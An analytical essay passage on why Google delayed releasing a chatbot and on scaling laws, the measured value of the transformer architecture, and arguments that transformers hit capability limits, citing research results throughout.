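Doubts about quality were well founded. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, tested a version of the model with 137 billion weights and access to a search tool. When its replies made claims about the world, known sources supported 73.2% of them. The tool did catch some errors. In one conversation, the model's first draft claimed that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired Miró, although he was active until the late 1960s and her first solo exhibitions were in the early 1970s. After using the tool,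 the model replaced the claim with one it had found a source for. Larger models were not much safer without extra training, and even the final version remained far below human level on safety and factual support. In creative work, LaMDA also produced dull sentences full of clichés, according to Fortune (2023).

But Google released Bard while these problems were still unsolved. Bard drew on the same line of work as LaMDA, and its first previews contained factual errors. The company told the Journal that it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect, because people were so excited about chatbots. Google had improved LaMDA in the meantime, but the arrival of ChatGPT better explains why Google suddenly changed its standard for release.

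Fear of embarrassment fits this timing better, since people would blame Google less for its chatbot's errors once they were used to ChatGPT's. Google had reason to be afraid. Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay in 2016 after users provoked it into supporting Hitler, and in 2020 Google had a public dispute with its researcher Timnit Gebru over a paper on the risks of language models. Brin (2025), in *Google Origins and AI Futures*, said the company was "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things". Sergey Brin co-founded Google and sits on its parent company's board, but he gave up his executive role in 2019, so he may not have witnessed the decisions.

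The evidence that Google was protecting its search revenue is less direct. The Journal's sources, who included current and former employees, said executives worried about the company's reputation and its search advertising, which brought in most of its parent's nearly $283 billion of revenue in 2022. The Journal's report cites no document in which an executive turned down a chatbot to protect advertising. In *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*, a Washington Post story from May 2023, Mustafa Suleyman denied that Google had been cautious and said "they weren't willing to undermine their existing revenue streams and business models". Suleyman had co-founded DeepMind and worked at Google, but by then he was running a rival chatbot company. He later became head of AI at Microsoft, and in ITPro's *‘LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT’* he argued that an earlier release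 might have changed the course of the industry.

Microsoft's behaviour gives Suleyman some support. After Tay, Microsoft had at least as much reason as Google to fear that a chatbot would embarrass it, but it was quicker to add one to its search engine, where it had far less revenue to lose. The comparison is imperfect because ChatGPT had already shown that the public would tolerate mistakes. A company can also be cautious without having a profitable business to protect. In 2019 OpenAI, which had no search engine, at first withheld its model GPT-2 from the public because it feared people would use it for mass deception.

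The two motives are also hard to separate in Google's case. People use its search engine because they trust the results, and advertisers pay to reach those people, so an executive who worried that a chatbot would give wrong answers was also worrying about revenue, whether or not they said so.

Ordinary slowness explains another part of the delay. Brin admitted that Google did not take the transformer paper very seriously and spent too little on the computing power to scale it. The sizes of the models support his account, at least for chatbots. In 2020 OpenAI published GPT-3, which had 67 times as many weights as Meena, and Google did not publish its paper on the full-sized LaMDA until January 2022. But slowness cannot explain why executives turned down a working chatbot more than once. Most likely, they had good reason to doubt its answers, feared those answers would harm a trusted and very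 profitable product, and saw no rival that would gain much if they waited.

### An incumbent that caught up

Of the theories about established firms, Christensen's fits the delay best. BERT made search better for the people who already used it, and Google adopted it within about a year. A chatbot was good enough for drafting or entertainment, but it was worse at providing reliable information, which those people wanted most. Henderson and Clark's theory fits poorly, because Google's engineers understood the new design well enough to build a strong chatbot before ChatGPT existed. Gilbert and Newbery's argument helps explain the timing. Google had published the transformer, so an early launch would not have kept competitors out, and Google moved fast once a competitor had arrived.

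The next step in Christensen's account has not happened so far. In September 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT appeared, a federal judge wrote that Google was still dominant in search and that no existing rival had taken market share from it. The judge left open whether generative AI would change this, in a ruling quoted in MediaPost's *Google AI Created Unknowns In Judge's Search Remedies*. Brin attributes the company's recovery to its long research on neural networks, its large data centres and the AI chips it had been designing for about 12 years. Google also got Shazeer and De Freitas back in August 2024 as part of a deal to license Character's technology. The deal resembles the strategy of Salant's incumbent, which lets others take the risk and buys the result, except that Google had done the original research itself.

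The case supports the incentive claim less than it first appears to. Google paid for the research that replaced its own recurrent translation system, allowed its employees to publish it, and was using the new architecture in its most important product about two years later. It held back one kind of product, the public chatbot. A frontier lab might do the same if a new architecture first appeared in a product that threatened its existing sales. But Google's use of BERT suggests that the lab would quickly adopt a new architecture that simply made its current models better or cheaper.

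## 2019–2025: scaling laws, and how much an architecture is worth

Between 2019 and 2022, several influential results suggested that few new architectures would make models much better for the same money, because scale mattered far more than design. Later experiments support this for small changes to the transformer, but also suggest that the move from recurrent networks to transformers helped more than all the small changes since.

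### The bitter lesson

Sutton argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods that can use more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a subject. The computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program in an understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs with built-in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

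Sutton's explanation is that computing power keeps getting cheaper, while researchers plan as if they will always have the same amount. Building in human knowledge helps at first, but the improvement levels off, and the added complexity makes it harder to use more computing power later.

Sutton's essay is weaker evidence against new architectures than it may seem. He criticised building human knowledge into AI systems, and the two methods he recommended, search and learning, are compatible with many kinds of network. The transformer was a new design that succeeded partly because it could use more computing power. Sutton's argument would support replacing it with a design that used computing power even better, though it would count against one that copied a theory of how the mind works. His examples are also all successes, so they can't show how often a general method scaled well for a while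 and then stalled.

### Scaling laws

To measure how much scale helps, Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights, not counting embeddings, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. The loss fell as a power law, so each tenfold increase in scale cut it by the same percentage. It fell as N^−0.076 with the number of weights N, as D^−0.095 with the number of training tokens D, and as C^−0.050 with the amount of compute C, provided nothing else limited the model. Doubling the number of weights therefore lowered the loss by about 5%, and using ten times as much compute lowered it by about 11%.

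"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" found that performance depended "strongly on scale, weakly on model shape". A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. "Shape" here means the proportions of a transformer, such as the number and width of its layers. It doesn't cover the operations inside the layers, which did matter in the paper's comparison of transformers with LSTMs.

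In 2022 a team at DeepMind revised these laws. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a formula to the results of more than 400 training runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss on text the model has not seen. E is the irreducible loss, which remains because even a perfect model could not always predict which of several sensible words a writer chose. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of weights, N, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text, D. The exponents α and β determine how fast the two terms shrink as N and D grow. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

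Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so on a fixed budget a larger model has to make do with less text. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended spending most of any increase on size. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla. According to DeepMind (2022), the compute used for its earlier model Gopher would have been better spent on a model a quarter of the size with four times as much data. The formula shows why:

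| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | about 0.3 trillion | 1.3 trillion |
| Irreducible loss (E) | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Loss from limited size (A/N^α) | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Loss from limited text (B/D^β) | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Predicted loss (L) | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Chinchilla clearly outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tests, even though the difference of 0.05 looks small. It averaged 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic and professional subjects. The conference version, *An Empirical Analysis of Compute-Optimal Large Language Model Training* (2022), describes this score as a 7% improvement over Gopher. The gain came from dividing the compute budget differently, without a new architecture.

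The fitted numbers are less certain than the general pattern. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed part of the original data and estimated the irreducible loss at about 1.8. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula fits the original runs well but becomes less accurate the further it extrapolates to larger runs.

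The formula contains no term for architecture, so a new design can only change the constants other than E, which depends on the text. Lowering A or B saves some compute at every scale, while raising α or β gives an advantage that grows as models get larger.

### Constant gains and growing gains

Researchers usually measure the value of a new design by its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much compute the old design would need to match its performance. Some improvements give the same gain at every scale, while others give a larger gain at larger scales because their loss falls faster as compute increases.

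Suppose the reducible error, which is the loss minus E, falls as C^−0.05 for the old design and as C^−0.055 for the new one. To match the new design at compute C, the old design needs compute C′, where C′^−0.05 = C^−0.055. So C′ = C^1.1, and the gain, C′/C, is C^0.1. If the designs are equally good in a small test, the gain with a million times more compute is 1,000,000^0.1, or about 4.

The table compares this design with two others. One is a refinement with a constant gain of 1.5, and the other has the steeper exponent but starts out half as efficient as the old design.

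| Compute relative to the small test | Refinement | Steeper design, level at the start | Steeper design, behind at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

A researcher who ran only the small test would keep the refinement and discard both steeper designs, although both are better at the largest scale. Tests at several sizes would help, but the differences in error are small. With 100 times the compute, the design that started level has a reducible error only 2.3% lower than the old design's. Even the fourfold gain at the end corresponds to an error only 7% lower. Random variation between runs could hide differences this small, and so could a few years' head start in tuning the old design.

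Small tests can also make a design look better than it is. Alex Paino, who helped to train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Only an organisation that can afford large experiments can find out which designs scale well, so the frontier labs are better placed than most start-ups to recognise them.

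### Most changes to the transformer add little

By 2021 researchers had proposed dozens of improvements to the transformer, yet most leading models used few of them. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang, Chung and colleagues rebuilt more than 40 of them in the same code and compared each with a standard transformer of 223 million weights. They kept the training settings fixed and tested the models on language understanding, summarisation, question answering and translation.

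Most of the modifications brought no meaningful improvement. The useful ones were mainly small changes, such as a different nonlinear function in the feed-forward layer, or changes that added weights or made the model slower. Several other useful ones had been invented in the same code the team was using, which suggests that published gains often depended on details of the implementation. To check for their own mistakes, Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to review the new versions. All six who replied confirmed that the code was correct. But keeping the settings fixed may have penalised designs that needed different settings.

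Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 newer modifications and models of 1.2 billion weights. They trained the standard model three times from different random starting points to see how much its score varied by chance. Only two modifications were clearly better than the standard model after allowing for the number of comparisons, and five were clearly worse. The better of the two raised the average score on 12 tests from 48.3% to 49.2%. The other failed to train in each of three attempts at 3 billion weights.

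These results are good evidence that refining a transformer's parts seldom helps much. They are weaker evidence on whether a new architecture could bring a large improvement, because Zhao and colleagues deliberately left out designs that were not transformers, and Narang and colleagues tested each design at only one size.

In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained more than 100 models of ten designs, with between 15 million and 40 billion weights. The table gives the loss for four of the designs. The Evolved Transformer, produced by an automated search, combines attention with convolution. The lightweight convolution model mixes neighbouring tokens instead of using attention, and Performer approximates attention with computation that grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

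| Approximate number of weights | Transformer | Evolved Transformer | Lightweight convolution | Performer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16–19 million | 2.47 | 2.45 | 2.50 | 2.88 |
| 60–79 million | 2.02 | 2.04 | 2.10 | 2.44 |
| 210–224 million | 1.75 | 1.79 | 1.95 | 2.23 |
| 0.7–1.0 billion | 1.61 | 1.62 | 1.76 | 2.16 |
| 2.2–2.9 billion | 1.49 | 1.55 | 1.75 | not tested |

At the smallest size, the Evolved Transformer performed slightly better than the standard transformer, and the convolution model nearly matched it. At the largest size, both performed worse than the standard transformer, even though they used more compute. Of the ten designs, the standard transformer improved fastest with scale, though it was not the best at every size. The training recipe came from T5, an earlier transformer, so it may have suited the standard design best. Even so, the rankings changed enough that a comparison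 at one size is poor evidence about another.

Changing how a model produces text doesn't necessarily change the slope either. Diffusion language models fill in many tokens at once over several passes, instead of writing from left to right. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found that their loss falls with exponents similar to those of standard models.

### What the transformer was worth

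The gains from better methods have been large in total. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used published results for 103 transformers and 127 other language models to estimate how quickly the compute needed to reach a given loss fell. Their estimate implies that efficiency doubled about every eight months, or rose about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They estimated that the transformer contributed a gain of about sevenfold. Because gains multiply, they compared the two figures on a logarithmic scale, where the transformer accounted for about a fifth of the total, or nearly two years of progress.

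That calculation treats the transformer's advantage as a single multiplier. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tested whether the advantage grew with scale. They trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million weights and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million, tuning the learning rate separately for each type. They then subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a line to the best results. The remaining loss fell as C^−0.093 for transformers and as C^−0.067 for LSTMs, where C is training compute. LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as transformers to reach a remaining loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5.

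When Gundlach and colleagues extended these lines to larger budgets, the gain reached a factor of about 77 at 2017 compute levels and 352 at 2023 levels. They attributed another factor of 3.7 to the change from Kaplan's recipe for dividing the budget to Chinchilla's, and 2.6 to all the other improvements they considered. Multiplying the 2023 gain by these two factors gives about 3,360, and the 2023 gain and the change of recipe account for 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale. By contrast, reversing four popular changes made to transformers since 2017 hardly altered the exponent.

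If this is right, scale mattered so much partly because the transformer made good use of it, which qualifies the case that scale matters more than design. Compute for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, so a 352-fold gain is worth about four years of growth. An LSTM trained with a 2023 budget would only have matched a transformer trained with a 2019 budget.

But the experiments used at most about 10^18 operations, and the figure for 2023 assumes 1.3 × 10^22, more than 10,000 times as many. Epoch AI objected to an even longer extrapolation in the study's first version, because a slope measured in small models may not hold in large ones. Even if the line still passes through the measured results at 10^16 operations, changing the difference between the exponents by a quarter moves the total from 3,360 to as low as 485 or as high as 35,860. Researchers have also spent far less effort on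 scaling LSTMs, and better settings might narrow the gap. So the finding that the gain grows with scale is more reliable than the figure of 352.

The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Suppose a series of ever-larger transformers uses a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only some of the network's feed-forward parts. If this design always gives a gain of 2 over an ordinary transformer, that gain doesn't grow from year to year. But Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the design's gain over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, because the models are getting larger. A forecaster could mistake this growth for a steady flow of new inventions. In practice, the gain from a mixture of experts over an ordinary transformer may not be constant. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites estimates of 7 and 20 at larger scales,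 which would mean that a much smaller change than replacing attention can also have a gain that grows with scale.

Estimates of the current rate of progress don't isolate the contribution of architecture, because they also include gains from better data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study in which efficiency improved roughly two- to sixfold a year. In a 2026 article for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study of published results, estimated about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. He also accepted the criticism that his earlier work had assumed every lab's methods were equally good at any given time. His new estimate also includes gains from training after the initial stage of text prediction.

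In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to separate the effects of better data from those of better models. They took a representative model recipe and a public text collection from each of several years between 2019 and 2025, trained models using different combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With up to 10^19 operations, better data produced a gain of 12.0 over the whole period, and better model recipes produced a gain of 3.7. The recipes included better optimisers and training schedules, so architecture alone accounted for even less.

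Patel and Han caution that many changes to the model mattered because they kept very large training runs stable and affordable, a benefit that small runs can't measure. Careful data filtering may also matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from poorer text. All their recipes were transformers, so unlike Gundlach's experiment, theirs measures the gain from six years of refinement rather than from replacing the architecture.

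### Lower loss and greater ability

Most of these comparisons rank designs by loss, on the assumption that a model that predicts text better is also more capable. This works fairly well within one design, as Chinchilla showed, but is much less reliable between designs. In the experiments by Tay and colleagues, a standard transformer with 738 million weights had the same loss, 1.61, as a 2.9-billion-weight Funnel Transformer, which shortens the text as it passes through the layers. Yet on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the standard transformer scored 78.3 and Funnel Transformer only 68.0.

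Zhao and colleagues found an even larger discrepancy when they replaced softmax in the attention formula with a function that scores each token separately. The loss rose by only 2.4%, but the average score on their 12 tests fell from 48% to 32%. Loss is an average over every token, and most tokens are parts of ordinary sentences that many networks can predict. If a network did badly on the few tokens that depend on combining distant facts, its average loss might not rise much.

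Replacing loss with benchmark scores solves only part of the problem, since the result then depends on the choice of benchmarks. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) pointed out that newer models such as Qwen3 train on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions designed to improve their scores. He thought the older Llama 2, trained mostly on ordinary web pages, would probably know more about obscure forum posts from 2008. A compute-equivalent gain is therefore always a gain on particular tasks. No one has measured it for learning a new job over several months or having an important scientific idea, abilities that some definitions of AGI require.

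The measure also assumes that the old design would reach the target performance with enough compute. Gundlach and colleagues note that if the old design levels off below that target, the gain has no finite value. If the architecture claim is right, transformers level off in this way on some ability that AGI requires. A smoothly falling loss curve can't rule this out, because the loss could keep falling towards its minimum without that ability ever appearing. To support the claim, its advocates have to identify such an ability and explain why a transformer could not acquire it.

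## 2019–2025: arguments that transformers have a ceiling

Since 2019, researchers have named several abilities they think a transformer cannot acquire at any size. Qureshi, Sapkota and colleagues (2025) put this most bluntly in *Thinking Beyond Tokens*, arguing that scaling does not give a model persistent memory or a sense of itself as an agent, and that these limits are "architectural, not parametric". But they most often blame next-token prediction, which is a training objective that developers could also use to train a network without attention.

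An argument counts against the architecture if a different network, trained in the same way, would escape the problem. It counts against the training method if the same transformer would escape after different training. Some arguments apply to any finite system, including a person. The five best-known ones divide roughly like this:

| Argument | Mainly against | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed number of layers cannot follow a long chain of changes | The architecture, if it must answer at once | A recurrent network, or a transformer that writes out its working |
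| Small errors multiply over a long answer | Any finite system that cannot correct itself | A system that finds and repairs its errors |
| Models need far more text than children do | Unclear: the training method, the architecture or both | A child and, on some tests, a transformer trained on little text |
| The weights stay frozen after release | The training method | A transformer that its developer keeps training |
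| Models fail at long problems made of easy steps | Mostly the training method and the test conditions | The same network with different training or a better harness |

### What a fixed number of layers can do

Suppose five balls sit in five numbered boxes, and a text lists a long series of swaps, such as boxes 1 and 3, then boxes 3 and 5. A person would find where a ball ends up by going through the swaps in order. A recurrent network can do the same, because its state can hold the current arrangement and change at each swap. A transformer takes in all the swaps together and has a fixed number of layers to combine them.

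A transformer could combine the swaps in parallel. One layer might merge each pair of neighbouring swaps into a single rearrangement, the next might merge the pairs into fours, and so on. About 1,000 swaps would take 10 layers, and a million would take 20. The number of layers needed grows slowly with the length of the series, but for any network with a fixed number of layers, some series are too long for this method.

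Some tasks have a shortcut. If a text describes someone flipping a light switch, only the number of flips matters, and attention can count them all at once. Swaps are harder because their order matters. Swapping the contents of boxes 1 and 3, then of boxes 3 and 5, moves a ball from box 1 to box 5, but doing the swaps in the opposite order moves it to box 3. Mathematicians know more complicated shortcuts for up to four objects but none for five. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) explains that any other task in the same family of state-tracking problems can be rewritten as a series of rearrangements of five or more objects.

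The first proofs of a limit concerned the simple task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s. Hahn's *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019) begins with a simplified transformer in which each attention head attends to exactly one token. It shows that fixing a small share of the symbols in the right way can make the heads attend to those fixed symbols, layer by layer, until the output depends on only a handful of the rest. Changing any single symbol changes the correct answer, so a network whose output doesn't depend on most of the remaining symbols must get some strings wrong.

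For ordinary attention, which spreads its weight over many tokens, Hahn could prove only that one symbol's influence on the output shrinks in inverse proportion to the length of the text. The network becomes less confident, but its answer can still be correct. In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) constructed a transformer that answers the even-or-odd question with perfect accuracy, and they restored its confidence using the step that rescales the numbers in each layer. This removed the simplest example of a ceiling, though training is not guaranteed to find weights that work.

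A broader limit has held up better. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, compared the transformer to a circuit of simple switches, each of which turns on when enough of its inputs are on. Assuming that the network stores its numbers with realistic precision, they proved that a circuit with a fixed number of layers can reproduce whatever the transformer computes in one pass. A longer text needs more switches but no more layers, so the circuit can perform only a fixed number of steps in sequence. Merrill and Sabharwal suggested that this limit comes from the parallel processing that makes transformers fast to train, and that any equally parallel network will have a similar one.

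Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) proved in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* that common versions of state-space models, which carry a fixed-size summary through the text, have the same limit as transformers. In their experiments, neither kind of model learned to track rearrangements of five objects with a fixed number of layers, while a simple recurrent network did so with one layer. The limit therefore applies to a family of highly parallel architectures, and replacing attention does not by itself remove it.

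The proof has two other weaknesses as evidence of a ceiling. It extends from shallow circuits to the balls and boxes only by assuming the conjecture that no such circuit can track five objects at every length. Most specialists believe this, but Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) note in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that nobody has even ruled out that these circuits can solve every problem solvable in polynomial time, the class that computer scientists usually treat as practical. The proof also applies only to texts above some length, which it does not specify. If each merge took four layers, a network of 80 layers could in principle combine about a million swaps.

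### Written steps and their cost

Merrill and Sabharwal excluded models that read their own output, as a language model does whenever it writes more than one token. If the model writes down the new arrangement after every swap, each step needs only the last arrangement and the next swap. The text then serves as the model's state, like the state of a recurrent network. According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), a transformer that answers at once can do only a number of sequential operations limited by its depth, but it can do T of them if it first writes T intermediate tokens.

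Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much each amount of writing adds, for a slightly idealised transformer and an input of n tokens:

| Written steps | For n = 1,000 | What the transformer can do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Shallow parallel computation |
| About log n | about 10 | Hardly anything more |
| About n | about 1,000 | Track any system with a fixed number of possible states, including the five boxes |
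| About n² | about 1,000,000 | Find out whether one-way links lead from one point in a network to another |
| Any fixed power of n | no single figure | Solve every problem in polynomial time, and no others |

With enough writing, then, a transformer can do whatever an ordinary computer can do in the same amount of time. But every written token requires another pass through the whole network, and Merrill and Sabharwal thought that the largest amounts of writing would take too much computation to be practical. The model can't always shorten its working, either. For transformers with the one-token attention that Hahn studied, *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) proved, without relying on the conjecture, that the working for the problem of one-way links must grow at least in proportion to the number of links. The claim is then about how efficient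 transformers are rather than what they can do. A network that could do the same steps internally, without a token for each, might need much less computation, and several of the proposed alternatives try to do this.

Models seem to depend on their written steps even on tasks that provably don't require them. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) tested open models on rearrangements of five objects and on two similar tasks that have shortcuts. Replacing the written steps with filler of the same length reduced accuracy to the baseline on all three. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) used four letters in four boxes, few enough for a shortcut. It altered the arrangement partway through a written solution to see whether a model would continue from the false arrangement, and found that larger models follow their written steps more than smaller ones do.

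Writing out steps does not guarantee success on long inputs either. In *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), frontier models did well on simpler kinds of state tracking but fell to chance on harder kinds once inputs reached 10,000 to 64,000 tokens. The proofs cannot explain this result, because some of the failed tasks have shortcuts, but an error somewhere in thousands of steps could.

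### Errors that multiply

In a 2023 lecture, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a co-recipient of the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, argued that errors accumulate as a model writes. If each token has a probability e of taking an answer outside the set of correct answers, the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is (1 − e)^n. When e is 0.001, this gives 0.37 for 1,000 tokens and 0.00005 for 10,000. LeCun concluded that models that write one token at a time could not be fixed without a major redesign.

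The formula assumes that every token carries the same independent risk of error. Suppose instead that the model errs at a rate of 0.01 per token on one question in ten and makes no errors on the rest. The average rate is still 0.001, but the model gets 90% of its 10,000-token answers right. Real errors probably cluster like this, since a model that misinterprets a question tends to go wrong throughout its answer, and most tokens may be easy to predict when it interprets the question correctly.

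The formula also assumes that no error can be repaired. Suppose a model goes wrong with probability 0.001 at each token but, once wrong, recovers with probability 0.01 at each token. As the answer gets longer, the chance that the model is on a correct path levels off at 0.01/(0.01 + 0.001), or 91%. With a recovery rate of 0.1, the figure is 99%. If the model can repair all but 1% of its errors, LeCun's formula applies only to that 1%, and the chance of avoiding such errors for 10,000 tokens is 90%.

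LeCun could reply that an answer with a repaired error never left the set of correct answers. That would preserve the formula, but e would then be the rate of permanent errors, which nobody can determine from the mistakes visible in a model's text. That rate could be tiny in programming, where tests expose mistakes, and much larger in work where a bad decision shows up only months later.

The formula applies equally to a recurrent network that writes one token at a time and to a person who never checks their work, because nothing in it depends on attention. Training matters, though, because a model that has only learned to continue human text has had little practice recovering from its own mistakes. Reinforcement learning can provide that practice by having the model attempt problems and rewarding successful attempts. The argument is best read as a reason long tasks require error correction,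 which a transformer can learn.

### A child's words and a model's tokens

Children learn to talk from far fewer words than language models are trained on. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) puts a child's total at under 100 million words. DeepMind trained Chinchilla on about a trillion words, 10,000 times as many. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens.

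Making the model larger would not be enough to close this gap. Under the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, limited text adds 2.18 to the loss of a model trained on 100 million words (about 133 million tokens), compared with less than 0.2 for Chinchilla. Even an infinitely large transformer trained on 100 million words would therefore have a loss of about 3.9, twice Chinchilla's. This estimate is rough because it extrapolates to far less text than the original experiments used and assumes that the model is trained on each piece of text about once.

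The comparison is unfair to the model in some ways. A model's loss includes how well it predicts legal contracts, Python code and Finnish newspapers, which a twelve-year-old would predict badly. Children also get replies when they speak, and they see and touch what people are talking about. LeCun estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old has taken in about 10^15 bytes through the eyes, some 50 times as much as the text used to train a large model. But blind children learn to talk too, so the volume of visual data can't be the whole explanation.

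Evolution may have given children a head start, but that head start can't have been a trained network in the usual sense. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which fit in less than a gigabyte, while Chinchilla's 70 billion weights take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. But the genome is large enough to specify a better architecture or a better learning rule. This is the most promising version of the argument for a new design, though it doesn't show whether the advantage comes from the architecture or the learning rule.

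The BabyLM contest partly tested whether models can learn language from as little data as people do. Entrants trained models on no more than 100 million words, though they could reuse them many times, and the organisers tested grammar, language understanding and generalisation. The winning entries used a modified transformer and outperformed models trained on trillions of words. Much of the gap between models and people in learning basic language skills therefore seems to come from how developers train transformers. The contest did not test whether a model could learn physics or a trade from as little experience as a person needs, and the gap in those areas remains unexplained.

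### Learning with frozen weights

A model that cannot change its weights might still learn from what it reads. Merrill and Sabharwal constructed a transformer with fixed weights that can carry out any shallow circuit described in its input, so its behaviour can change even though its weights do not. Google's Gemini Team gave a practical example in *Gemini 1.5* (2024). They put a grammar book and other materials on Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, into the model's context, the text it can draw on while it works. The model then translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had learned from the same materials.

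A context can therefore stand in for some learning, but it fills up. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example of a model's maximum. At an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words a minute, a person produces about 12,000 tokens an hour, so 256,000 tokens hold about 21 hours of talk, or less than three working days. A context of a million tokens holds about two working weeks. Once the context is full, the harness has to discard material or replace it with summaries, and someone must decide what to keep before knowing what will matter.

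Knowledge in the context also takes more computation to use than knowledge in the weights. The model must compare each new token with everything kept in the context, whereas a fact it learned in training adds no computation to a pass. A summary can also hold a client's preferences more easily than the skill that a mechanic or a radiologist picks up from thousands of cases and may not be able to put into words.

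These are good reasons to want models that keep learning. They are arguments against the transformer only if frequent updates would damage it more than they would damage some other network, which is a question for research on continual learning.

### Long problems made of easy steps

In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri, Lu and colleagues found that GPT-4 got only 59% of problems right when multiplying two three-digit numbers, although the task requires only single-digit multiplication and addition. Accuracy fell steeply as problems grew, both in multiplication and in the logic puzzles and optimisation task they tested. When they trained GPT-3 on many multiplications, it was nearly perfect at the sizes it had practised but failed at larger ones, even when the training examples included the working. They concluded that the models were matching fragments of calculations they had seen instead of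 learning a procedure that works at any size.

Merrill and Sabharwal cited these results as a sign that transformers struggle with sequential reasoning. But shallow circuits can multiply, so the limit on depth doesn't rule multiplication out. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, showed that success depended heavily on training. They trained GPT-2 Small, a transformer from 2019, to multiply with every step written out, then gradually removed the steps. The model learned to multiply nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy without writing any steps, while ordinary training could not get it past four digits.

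The harness can matter as much. Qureshi and colleagues cite an experiment in which the same GPT-4 network solved 4% of a set of number puzzles when it wrote out one line of reasoning, and 74% when software had it explore several lines, evaluate them and backtrack when one looked bad.

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple revived the argument in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), this time against reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to write long chains of working. They tested models on four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Reasoning models did better than ordinary ones on puzzles of medium difficulty, but beyond a certain difficulty both kinds scored zero. Giving the models the correct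 algorithm did not help much.

A collapse like this need not mean that a model has stopped reasoning. The shortest solution for N discs has 2^N − 1 moves, and one wrong move spoils the whole answer. With a constant, independent error rate and no repair, LeCun's formula gives these chances of a flawless list:

| Discs | Moves | Error rate of 0.1% per move | Error rate of 1% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
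| 4 | 15 | 99% | 86% |
| 7 | 127 | 88% | 28% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 0.003% |
| 15 | 32,767 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

Alex Lawsen raised other objections in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply he wrote with Anthropic's model Claude, partly as a joke. He pointed out that some of the larger River Crossing puzzles, in which a small boat must ferry a group across under certain rules, had no solution, so the models could not have passed. He also argued that the models reached their limit on output length, and reported that they could write a short program that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs.

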